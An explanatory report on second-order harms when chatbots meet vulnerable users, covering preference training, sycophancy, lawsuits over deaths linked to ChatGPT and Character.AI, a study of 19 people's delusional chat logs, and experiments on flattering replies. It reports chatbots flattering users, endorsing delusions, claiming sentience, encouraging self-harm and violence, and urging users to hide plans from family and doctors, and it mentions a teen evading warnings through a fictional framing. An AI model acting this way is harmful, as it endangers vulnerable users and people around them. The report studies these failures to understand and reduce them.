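# Second-order harms when language models meet vulnerable users

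## What is a second-order harm, and what makes a user vulnerable?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to what it reads. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people talk to such a model through a chat window. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some of those users are suicidal, psychotic, manic, lonely or very young when they use these systems. A fault that would only annoy most users, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, can seriously harm these people. Much of that harm comes after the faulty reply, in what the person believes and does, in how the chatbot then replies, in the lives of people nearby, and sometimes in the way the company fixes the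 fault. These later harms are called second-order harms.

### How companies build and update a chat model

A developer first collects an immense number of documents, many from the internet, and filters out duplicates and some harmful material. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numerical settings (its weights) when the prediction misses. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently, though not necessarily truthfully. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a sentence can be likely without being correct.

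Post-training shapes how the model talks to users. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good replies. They also use preference training to make the model give more of the replies that people, or a model that predicts people's ratings, score highly. Raters can like a reply that is bad for them, so preference training is a plausible cause when a chatbot flatters users.

The developer then combines the model with other parts, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block some harmful text, and releases the resulting chatbot. It then gathers feedback and updates the chatbot, often by fine-tuning the model further. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, one update can change the chatbot for every user at once, including those who preferred the old version.

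A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while someone chats with it. The context, which is the text the model processes before it replies, changes from one reply to the next. It includes the earlier messages in the conversation, so a false claim that a user made twenty messages ago is usually still in it.

Some chatbots also carry text from one conversation into another. OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One covers details the user has explicitly asked the chatbot to keep, and the other lets it draw on past chats. In April 2025 OpenAI added a method it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT curates memories from the chat history in the background. OpenAI notes that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Something a user wrote on a bad night in March can therefore shape a reply in June, even if she doesn't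 remember writing it.

### Misalignment, sycophancy and three clinical words

Misalignment here means a gap between how a model behaves and what its makers intend or its users' interests require. Some writers reserve the word for AI systems that pursue goals against their makers' wishes, but this broader sense implies no hostile intent. Makers' intentions can also conflict with users' interests. A companion chatbot (one that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, by design or in practice) might do what its maker wants by keeping a lonely user talking until four in the morning, and still fail her. The definition of alignment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for such conflicts, since the relevant intentions and values may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

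Misalignment is salient when it has become visible and consequential, even though the same fault may be barely noticeable in average use. The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Overpraising a birthday poem, for instance, does little harm.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, and that their culture or community does not share. Psychosis is a state in which someone loses touch with shared reality; its signs include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, typically with little sleep, racing thoughts, inflated confidence and risky decisions. A sycophantic model can tell a user that a delusion is true, but in mania it may do more damage by endorsing the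 user's confidence and spending.

### First-order and second-order harm

A first-order harm is in the model's output itself, such as a dangerous instruction or a false medical claim. A second-order harm comes from what follows the output, including changes in the user's beliefs and actions, the model's replies to those changes, effects on other people, and side effects of any correction.

Weidinger and colleagues use a made-up exchange to show the difference between first-order and second-order harms. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision and asks whether this is dangerous. The model replies that the user is probably just hungover. The symptoms are those of an aneurysm, and the false reassurance is a first-order harm. If the user goes back to bed instead of calling an ambulance, any harm that results is second-order.

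"Second-order harm" has no settled definition in the research literature, and similar terms mean quite different things. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses "secondary risks" for failures that emerge in benign use, when no one is attacking the model. That term describes how a failure starts rather than how far its effects spread. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates harms that result directly from the use of AI outputs from "negative externality" harms, such as those caused by the resources needed to run AI systems. Savings lost by following a chatbot's advice would probably count as a direct harm under that distinction. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) says that telling primary, secondary and tertiary impacts apart is "trickier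 than first meets the eye".

The choice of definition affects which harms a study can count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts each incident by the layer at which harm first occurred: the system's own outputs or behaviour, people's use of the system, or wider systems such as labour markets. Giving each incident one code keeps the counting consistent, but an incident that begins with a harmful wrong answer and ends with a family breaking up is counted only as a wrong answer.

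A second-order harm can occur without a first-order harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that some harms build up only over many exchanges, and that a reviewer might not be able to flag any single exchange as wrong. The paper is conceptual and relies on other people's studies for evidence, but the logical point still holds. A filter that checks replies one at a time can pass every one of them and miss the harm.

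### Four routes, and an invented example

Suppose a woman named Nadia asks a chatbot about her plan to sell hand-painted plant pots by subscription. The chatbot replies that the idea is exceptional and the market wide open. The market is crowded, so the reply already contains a first-order harm, though a small one. She spends her savings on stock. A week later she writes that she has committed everything and is too excited to sleep. The chatbot congratulates her on her courage and drafts a loan application, which she sends. Her sister objects. Nadia pastes her sister's message into the chat, the chatbot calls it unsupportive, and the sisters stop speaking. By winter Nadia talks to the chatbot most evenings. Then the company that makes it finds that the model flatters people and replaces it with a less warm one.

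Nadia spent her savings because she believed what she read, so the harm came through her own beliefs and actions. Weidinger and colleagues described this kind of harm before ChatGPT existed. They wrote that a reply endorsing harmful behaviour may lead a user to do something she would otherwise not have done, particularly if she treats the assistant as an authority. They also suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate one. They did not measure this, but their argument gives a reason to doubt that greater accuracy alone will prevent this kind of harm.

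The loan resulted from the model's reply to Nadia after she had changed. Her second message added her new conviction and her sleeplessness to the context, and the model produced text to match. When such exchanges continue, and the user and chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to a false belief, the conversation becomes a delusional spiral. The term is not a diagnosis. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, reports 300 simulations of a user and a chatbot in which each side's paranoia increased the other's. Simulations like these can show that the loop is possible, but not how often real people enter it.

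Nadia's sister never used the chatbot, but she too has lost a sister. Her loss is a harm through third parties, while Nadia's loss of support is a harm through Nadia's own beliefs and acts, so a single quarrel produces harm by both routes. Ifländer and colleagues give third parties a separate level in their classification. They cite research in which people who had used a sycophantic system felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to repair a conflict. A third party usually cannot read the conversation that turned someone against her, so she also has very little information to help her respond.

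The last harm came from the correction, when the maker withdrew the model and Nadia lost the companionship she had come to rely on, at a time when she had no savings and no sister to call. The withdrawal may still have been right, because it spares later users the flattery. Weidinger and colleagues warned more generally that a measure against one risk can aggravate another. Their example was filtering toxic speech, which can make a model work less well for some social groups.

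In a real case, people could dispute each of these links. Nadia might have bought the pots anyway, and the sisters might have fallen out over something else.

### Vulnerability as trait, state and situation

A user is vulnerable when their condition, age or present situation makes a given reply more likely to harm them than most other users. Vulnerability depends on the reply as well as the person. For example, praising a plan to go without sleep poses a considerable risk to someone with bipolar disorder, while a bad recipe is no riskier for them than for anyone else.

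Vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as a chronic psychotic disorder, or a passing state, such as grief, a run of sleepless nights, or a suicidal crisis. It can also come from a person's situation, such as isolation or a lack of access to care. Youth fits best under situation, since people grow out of it and much of the risk depends on which adults are around. These are practical categories, not a clinical standard, and they overlap. Nadia had no diagnosis, but sleeplessness made her vulnerable, and later so did isolation, which the chatbot had helped cause.

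*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the safety of a reply depends on who receives it. The researchers asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain questions about health and money. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written standard, then rated the replies' safety both for a generic user and with a particular user's profile in view. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising had written the profiles, weighing financial fragility, social support, health, and access to resources. The same replies scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

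The exact numbers are uncertain, because nobody checked the judge against human experts and each level of vulnerability was represented by three profiles per theme. The direction of the results was the same across all three models and both subjects.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether it helps when users say more about themselves. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but ratings made with and without the user's profile still differed by about a point. Poor choice of facts does not seem to explain the gap, because the five facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention were nearly the same five that the professionals ranked as most relevant to safety. However, what people say they would disclose may differ from what they actually type.

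A model usually cannot tell which kind of vulnerability applies, or whether any does, because it sees only the context. A user may not mention a diagnosis, or may not have one yet. A child may claim to be an adult. Mania often feels like unusually good health, so a manic user can honestly report being well. Saved memory may help with a lasting trait if the user has mentioned it, but it will not show how the user slept last night. *U-SafeBench*, the test set introduced in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), avoids this problem by giving the model the user's profile in advance. The paper lists this among its limitations, because a model without a profile cannot fully adapt its safety behaviour to the person.

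### More salient is not the same as less reversible

People who worry about chatbots and vulnerable users tend to claim both that a model's faults are more prominent with these users and that the resulting harm is harder to reverse, but the two claims need different evidence.

Assessing salience requires comparing users. Researchers can have the same reply rated against different user profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did. They can also test a model by having a second language model play a user with a stated condition and aim, and varying the condition. Transcripts from people who came to harm also help, though they provide little evidence about everyone else. None of these methods establishes how long a harm lasts. A safety score is a judgement about what a reply might do, so there is no actual person whose recovery researchers could follow.

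Judging reversibility requires a comparison over time, and the answer depends on whether we mean the fault in the model or the harm to the user. A developer can often reverse the fault by retraining the model or going back to an earlier version, but that does not return Nadia's savings. If the developer has published the model's weights for download, even the fault can't be fully reversed, because nobody can recall the copies.

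Either property can occur without the other. A manic user might send a resignation letter that a chatbot drafted and praised, and her employer might agree the next morning to forget it. The chatbot's fault would be obvious, but the harm would be brief. By contrast, Ifländer and colleagues fear a slow change in what users expect of other people, which the users would not notice and which could be hard to reverse. A finding that replies are less safe for vulnerable users therefore does not by itself support the claim that those users recover less well. Supporting that claim requires following the same people and measuring their beliefs, symptoms, money and relationships months after the conversations ended or the model changed, preferably in comparison with similar people who never had such conversations.

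## What has happened to people, and what do their conversations show?

Nadia is invented, but several real people have died or nearly died after long conversations with chatbots. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits. A complaint gives one side's account and quotes only the messages its writers chose. Chat logs are better evidence because they record what the person and the chatbot wrote, though even a complete log isn't enough to tell what the person would have done without the chatbot.

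### Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and within a few months he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. After his death his parents found more than 3,000 pages of conversations on his phone. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

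Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note, and took the place of the people close to him. Duffy (2025), in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*, quotes an exchange from the complaint that bears on second-order harm. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The reply was dangerous because it steered him away from people who could have stepped in, even though it contained no dangerous instruction.

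OpenAI confirmed to NBC News that the logs were real but said they did not reflect the "full context" of the model's responses, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). A spokesperson also acknowledged that safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also said he had sought information elsewhere and had got past warnings by claiming that his questions were about a fictional character.

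Both accounts could be accurate. A hundred referrals do not make up for a message advising a boy to hide things from his family, though the message does not prove that he would otherwise have lived.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and his companion played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company later that year. She alleges that he became intensely attached to the character and increasingly isolated, and that after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, it asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". Character.AI has replied publicly in general terms. Duffy notes that the company has said it aims to be "engaging and safe" and has pointed to features such as a separate model for teenagers.

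That line would be unremarkable in a fictional romance, but a boy who had been talking about death could take it as an invitation to die. A reviewer who saw only that message might well approve it, which is the difficulty Ifländer and colleagues described.

### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead in the home they shared. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide.

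Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube and Instagram, so part of the record was public before anyone sued. He called the chatbot Bobby and considered it his best friend. When he wrote that his mother had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT treated the story as credible. It put his risk of delusion at "near zero" and connected symbols on a restaurant receipt with his mother and a demon. In December 2025 the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had accepted every hint of Soelberg's delusional thinking and developed it into a world of conspiracies centred on him.

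The posts are good evidence that the chatbot endorsed his beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it started them or that he would not have killed his mother without the chatbot. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts. He also chose what to post, so replies in which the chatbot disagreed with him may be missing.

Adams took no part in these conversations. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief about their mother puts her at risk as well as the user, while agreeing with a false belief about physics can do only limited damage.

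### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade when Amazon told her in November 2025 that it was eliminating her position. She feared that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure medicine, was affecting her speech and concentration in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. She died in February, and her parents sued OpenAI in October.

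IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports her parents' allegations. They say ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, but then drew up a plan to cut her dose to zero in about 25 days. It advised her to conceal the change before a medical appointment and praised her refusal of a blood test as "a very robust avoidance strategy". When she described confusion and missing time, it said her brain was adjusting. When she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking on 9 February, it encouraged her to keep reducing the dose.

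Evidence from outside the complaint supports some of this. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) relays that *The New York Times* examined her chat logs and found that she had asked about her worries over the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. Her epilepsy specialist told the newspaper that withdrawing a treatment that controlled her seizures would have been inappropriate. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint cites a low level of lamotrigine in her body. Neither finding establishes that ChatGPT caused her death.

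OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention. Wan had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after her estimated date of death. Her family replies that OpenAI already knew GPT-4o had weaknesses. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* mentions an October 2025 OpenAI report that found GPT-5, the newer model, handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. That supports the family's point only indirectly, since Wan was asking about medicine.

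If the allegations are true, the plan was a first-order harm, but the chatbot's later replies may have mattered more. The chatbot explained away each new symptom that should have been a reason to stop. It also advised hiding the plan from the doctor, the person most likely to notice that something was wrong.

### Michael Lines

Michael Lines survived, so he can give his own account. He has bipolar disorder and was in a manic episode when he used GPT-4o in 2025. He says he began with routine questions about weightlifting and nutrition. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the suit he has since brought against the company.

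Lines alleges that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and that the chatbot then encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and at times posed as God. When he called for help, it allegedly did not give him a crisis line or suggest a doctor. After he told it that he had acted to end his life, it allegedly replied that he was "in control of the next step". Paramedics found him unconscious and revived him. A few days later, according to the suit, the chatbot tried to re-engage him with a question that reads like an invitation to try again.

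Looking back through his logs, Lines says the AI clearly made his episode worse. Few people are better placed to judge, but he is also a plaintiff, and the episode impaired his judgement at the time. So's account quotes no reply from OpenAI to the suit. The complaint cites the company's earlier admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

Kempermann and colleagues found that replies became somewhat safer when users disclosed more about themselves. Lines's lawyers claim that disclosure made the replies he received less safe, because the chatbot used what he had told it, including his diagnosis, to draw him in further.

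### Nineteen people's chat logs

Lawsuits mostly make excerpts of conversations public. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many participants came from a support group for such users, and others had appeared in widely read news stories.

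Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067, and one participant's logs made up almost a third of all the messages. Nine logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience, with some overlap. One user relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

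Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) reports that one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others suffered harms including ruined relationships and careers.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things a message might contain. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Some apply only to users' messages and some only to the chatbot's. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using earlier messages as context. A message counted as positive for a code if its score reached a cutoff.

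The definitions matter for reading the results. The code for a user's delusional thinking requires apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, and it excludes fiction, jokes, common religious beliefs and astrology. The code for a chatbot's claims of sentience is broader, covering both statements that the chatbot is conscious and any emotion it attributes to itself, such as "I love you".

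To check the model's labels, the team took ten messages the model had marked as positive for each code and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three raters, all co-authors of the paper, judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was .613 among the human raters and .566 between the model and the human majority. These values are respectable for such subjective judgements, but they leave room for many errors.

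Most of the model's errors were false positives. Among the 280 random messages, it gave a positive label 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Many of the study's percentages are probably too high, though the table shows that some labels were much more accurate than others. The percentages are averages across participants, so the heaviest user does not dominate them.

| What the message contains | Share of that speaker's messages | Model's positive labels that most human raters upheld |
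|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
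| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

With so few checks per label, the last column can only separate the fairly solid labels from the doubtful ones.

### Flattery, sentience and romance

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. (An early version of the paper also gave a figure above 80%, but the published version's summary keeps the lower one.) Much of this was simple affirmation, which is also common in harmless conversations. The researchers also describe a more specific pattern, in which the chatbot rephrased and extended a user's idea, then told the user that it was unique and had enormous implications. A chatbot told one user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The label that best captures this pattern, grand significance, is among the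 least reliable, and even the human raters agreed on it only slightly more often than chance would predict.

The evidence that chatbots present themselves as sentient, and that users treat them that way, is firmer. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and all 19 users treated it as sentient at some point. Such claims can be dangerous outside these logs too. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had begun to have episodes of confusion, died after falling as he hurried to catch a train. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real.

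Among the 19 participants, those who believed their chatbot was conscious often came to fear for its survival. Users worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its identity from one session to the next. Moore and colleagues thought these fears contributed to further delusions about AI developers. One user came to believe that a company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible.

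Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, nearly twice the rate at which users showed delusional thinking. These totals don't indicate who raised an idea first, so they don't establish that the chatbots led and the users followed.

The paper reports romantic messages in all 19 users' logs in one place, but in only 15 of them in another. The lower figure may count only participants who sent at least five messages that the model labelled romantic, since the paper's tables show 15 such people. The other four presumably sent between one and four each, and those few could be labelling errors. The safer figure to use is 15, which is also the one in the published summary.

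When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point in their conversations.

This result means only that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, because if two messages both fall halfway through their conversations, the one with more messages after it must belong to the longer conversation. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people may become romantic after talking for a long time. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

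### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The team then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, and it discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. A case can fall into more than one group. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, so acknowledging the feelings is not a fault. But in over 40% of cases, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm or refer the user to help within three messages.

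The replies to violent messages look worse. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. The paper's main text at one point gives 17% for encouragement, but this probably repeats the discouragement figure by mistake, since a figure caption and the published summary both give 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. The chatbot suggested that the man who believed a company had killed his AI girlfriend first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

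These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the two researchers confirmed the users' messages but relied on the language model's labels for the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, human raters upheld only three of the model's ten labels in each of three categories: encouraging violence, discouraging violence and encouraging self-harm. One message it had labelled as encouraging self-harm was about a resurrection ritual, and it was unclear whether the user was the one to be resurrected. The model may label replies more accurately when they come straight after an explicit threat, but the true rate of encouragement could still be well below 33.3%.

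The messages also came from very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The 33.3% therefore mostly describes how chatbots repeatedly answered a couple of people, and it can't be assumed to hold for the next user who threatens someone. It does show that the failure happens in real conversations and can happen to the same person more than once.

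### What a self-selected sample can show

All 19 participants believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and all but the most public cases had to come forward themselves. This makes their logs useful for studying what happens in severe cases. For example, users invent rituals to preserve a chatbot's identity, which a survey couldn't reveal. But the sample can't show how common such cases are. It probably also misses people who still believe their delusions, since they don't think they have any harm to report, and people who have died, since they can be included only if someone else hands over their logs.

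The researchers had no official diagnoses or measurements of the participants' mental health, and some logs covered only part of a person's history with chatbots, so the researchers could not tell whether a participant was already unwell when the conversations began. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Interviews can recover some of the background that logs leave out, but these participants were also self-selected, and they described the events after they had abandoned or begun to doubt their delusional beliefs.

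The choice of model also limits the findings. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Sycophancy and delusional content appeared in the GPT-5 chats too, so replacing the older model did not remove the problem, but there were too few of these chats to compare the two models fairly. A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis (2026) audited both models in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* and found that behaviour at one API endpoint reversed completely between tests two months apart. The 19 logs therefore show only how particular versions behaved at particular times. Members of the same group have since built a test for these behaviours in other models, described in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026).

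The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. If chatbots also flatter happy heavy users in 70% of their messages, then flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people came to harm, although it might still harm people already at risk. Moore and colleagues therefore say that their codes describe what happened to their participants and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones. To distinguish them, researchers would need logs from people who talked to the same models just as much and came to no harm.

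## Why does training on user approval produce these faults?

The 19 logs contain a great deal of flattery, but they don't show why the models produced it. Preference training is probably part of the cause, because people usually rate a reply within moments of reading it, before they know how the advice turned out.

### From a rating to a changed model

A developer could have the model write two replies to Nadia's question about selling plant pots by subscription. Reply A calls the idea exceptional. Reply B points out that the market is crowded and suggests selling twenty pots before buying more stock. A rater picks the reply she prefers, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices about all kinds of questions.

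Raters can't read every reply the model will write during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would choose. It gives each reply a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks reply A is 50%. The chance is about 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't include whether the pots sold, so if raters tend to pick the flattering reply, flattering replies end up with higher scores.

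The developer then trains the chat model to earn high scores. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model, even though nobody has instructed it to flatter.

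OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules, and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects the resulting model. Ordinary users provide rougher data than paid raters. Users seldom compare two replies, but some click thumbs up or thumbs down. A developer can turn those clicks into another reward signal, or train the chat model on them directly without a reward model.

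### Where approval and lasting interest diverge

Preference training works well when people can judge a reply immediately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite following instructions, explaining something clearly and producing code that runs as examples. They argue that preference training works much less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what users want to hear often differs from what would help them.

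Much of the difficulty is that the results of personal advice may take weeks to appear, and the developer rarely learns about them. Even if Nadia told the chatbot in winter that her savings were gone, the developer would have to work out which of several hundred replies had contributed. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training relies on user ratings because they are plentiful, while the outcome that matters is late and hard to observe.

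Ratings also come only from the person in the conversation. Nadia could give a thumbs up to the reply that called her sister unsupportive, but her sister could not rate it.

Ratings from vulnerable users are probably even less reliable. A manic user who reads that her plan is brilliant may sincerely approve of the reply. A month later she might rate it as the worst advice she ever received, but the developer gets only the first rating. A frightened or lonely user may also reward whatever brings relief that evening. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should train on later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, but they do not test this.

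### Eleven models compared with people

Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, began studying chatbots' personal advice after learning that undergraduates were using them to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford (2026). The resulting study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science*. It compared 11 models with human judgements and tested how flattering replies affect people. The October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with public weights. The team tested them between March and August 2025.

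The researchers used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, each with an answer from a newspaper-style columnist or a Reddit user
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all with the verdict that they were
- 6,560 statements describing an action that could harm the writer or someone else, such as forging a supervisor's signature

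They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position. For the forum posts, they asked each model for a verdict.

The paper's main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure is easy to misread. For the general advice questions, the paper reports an average of 48% and labels the results as differences from a human rate of 39%. This suggests percentage points, which would mean the models endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. If 48% is instead a relative increase, the models endorsed users about 58% of the time.

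The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had selected only posts where people did not side with the writer. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

Most replies to the advice questions took no explicit position, so these rates describe a minority of the replies. The median model had 885 usable replies to the 3,027 questions. The preprint reports that when the team counted the remaining replies in other ways, the models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did.

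A better objection concerns the people the models were compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. But in a passage that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that popular comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and her co-authors replied, under the same title, that no single human comparison is right because people use chatbots in so many roles. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider. They left open whether friends would have responded more or less like the models than strangers did. The study therefore shows that the models were more indulgent than disinterested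 strangers, though they may have been no more indulgent than loyal friends.

### What a flattering reply does to the person who reads it

The team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

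Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received affirming replies and people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
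| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, presumably because people had already formed a view of them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The analysis of these messages was exploratory, but it comes closer to measuring behaviour than a rating does.

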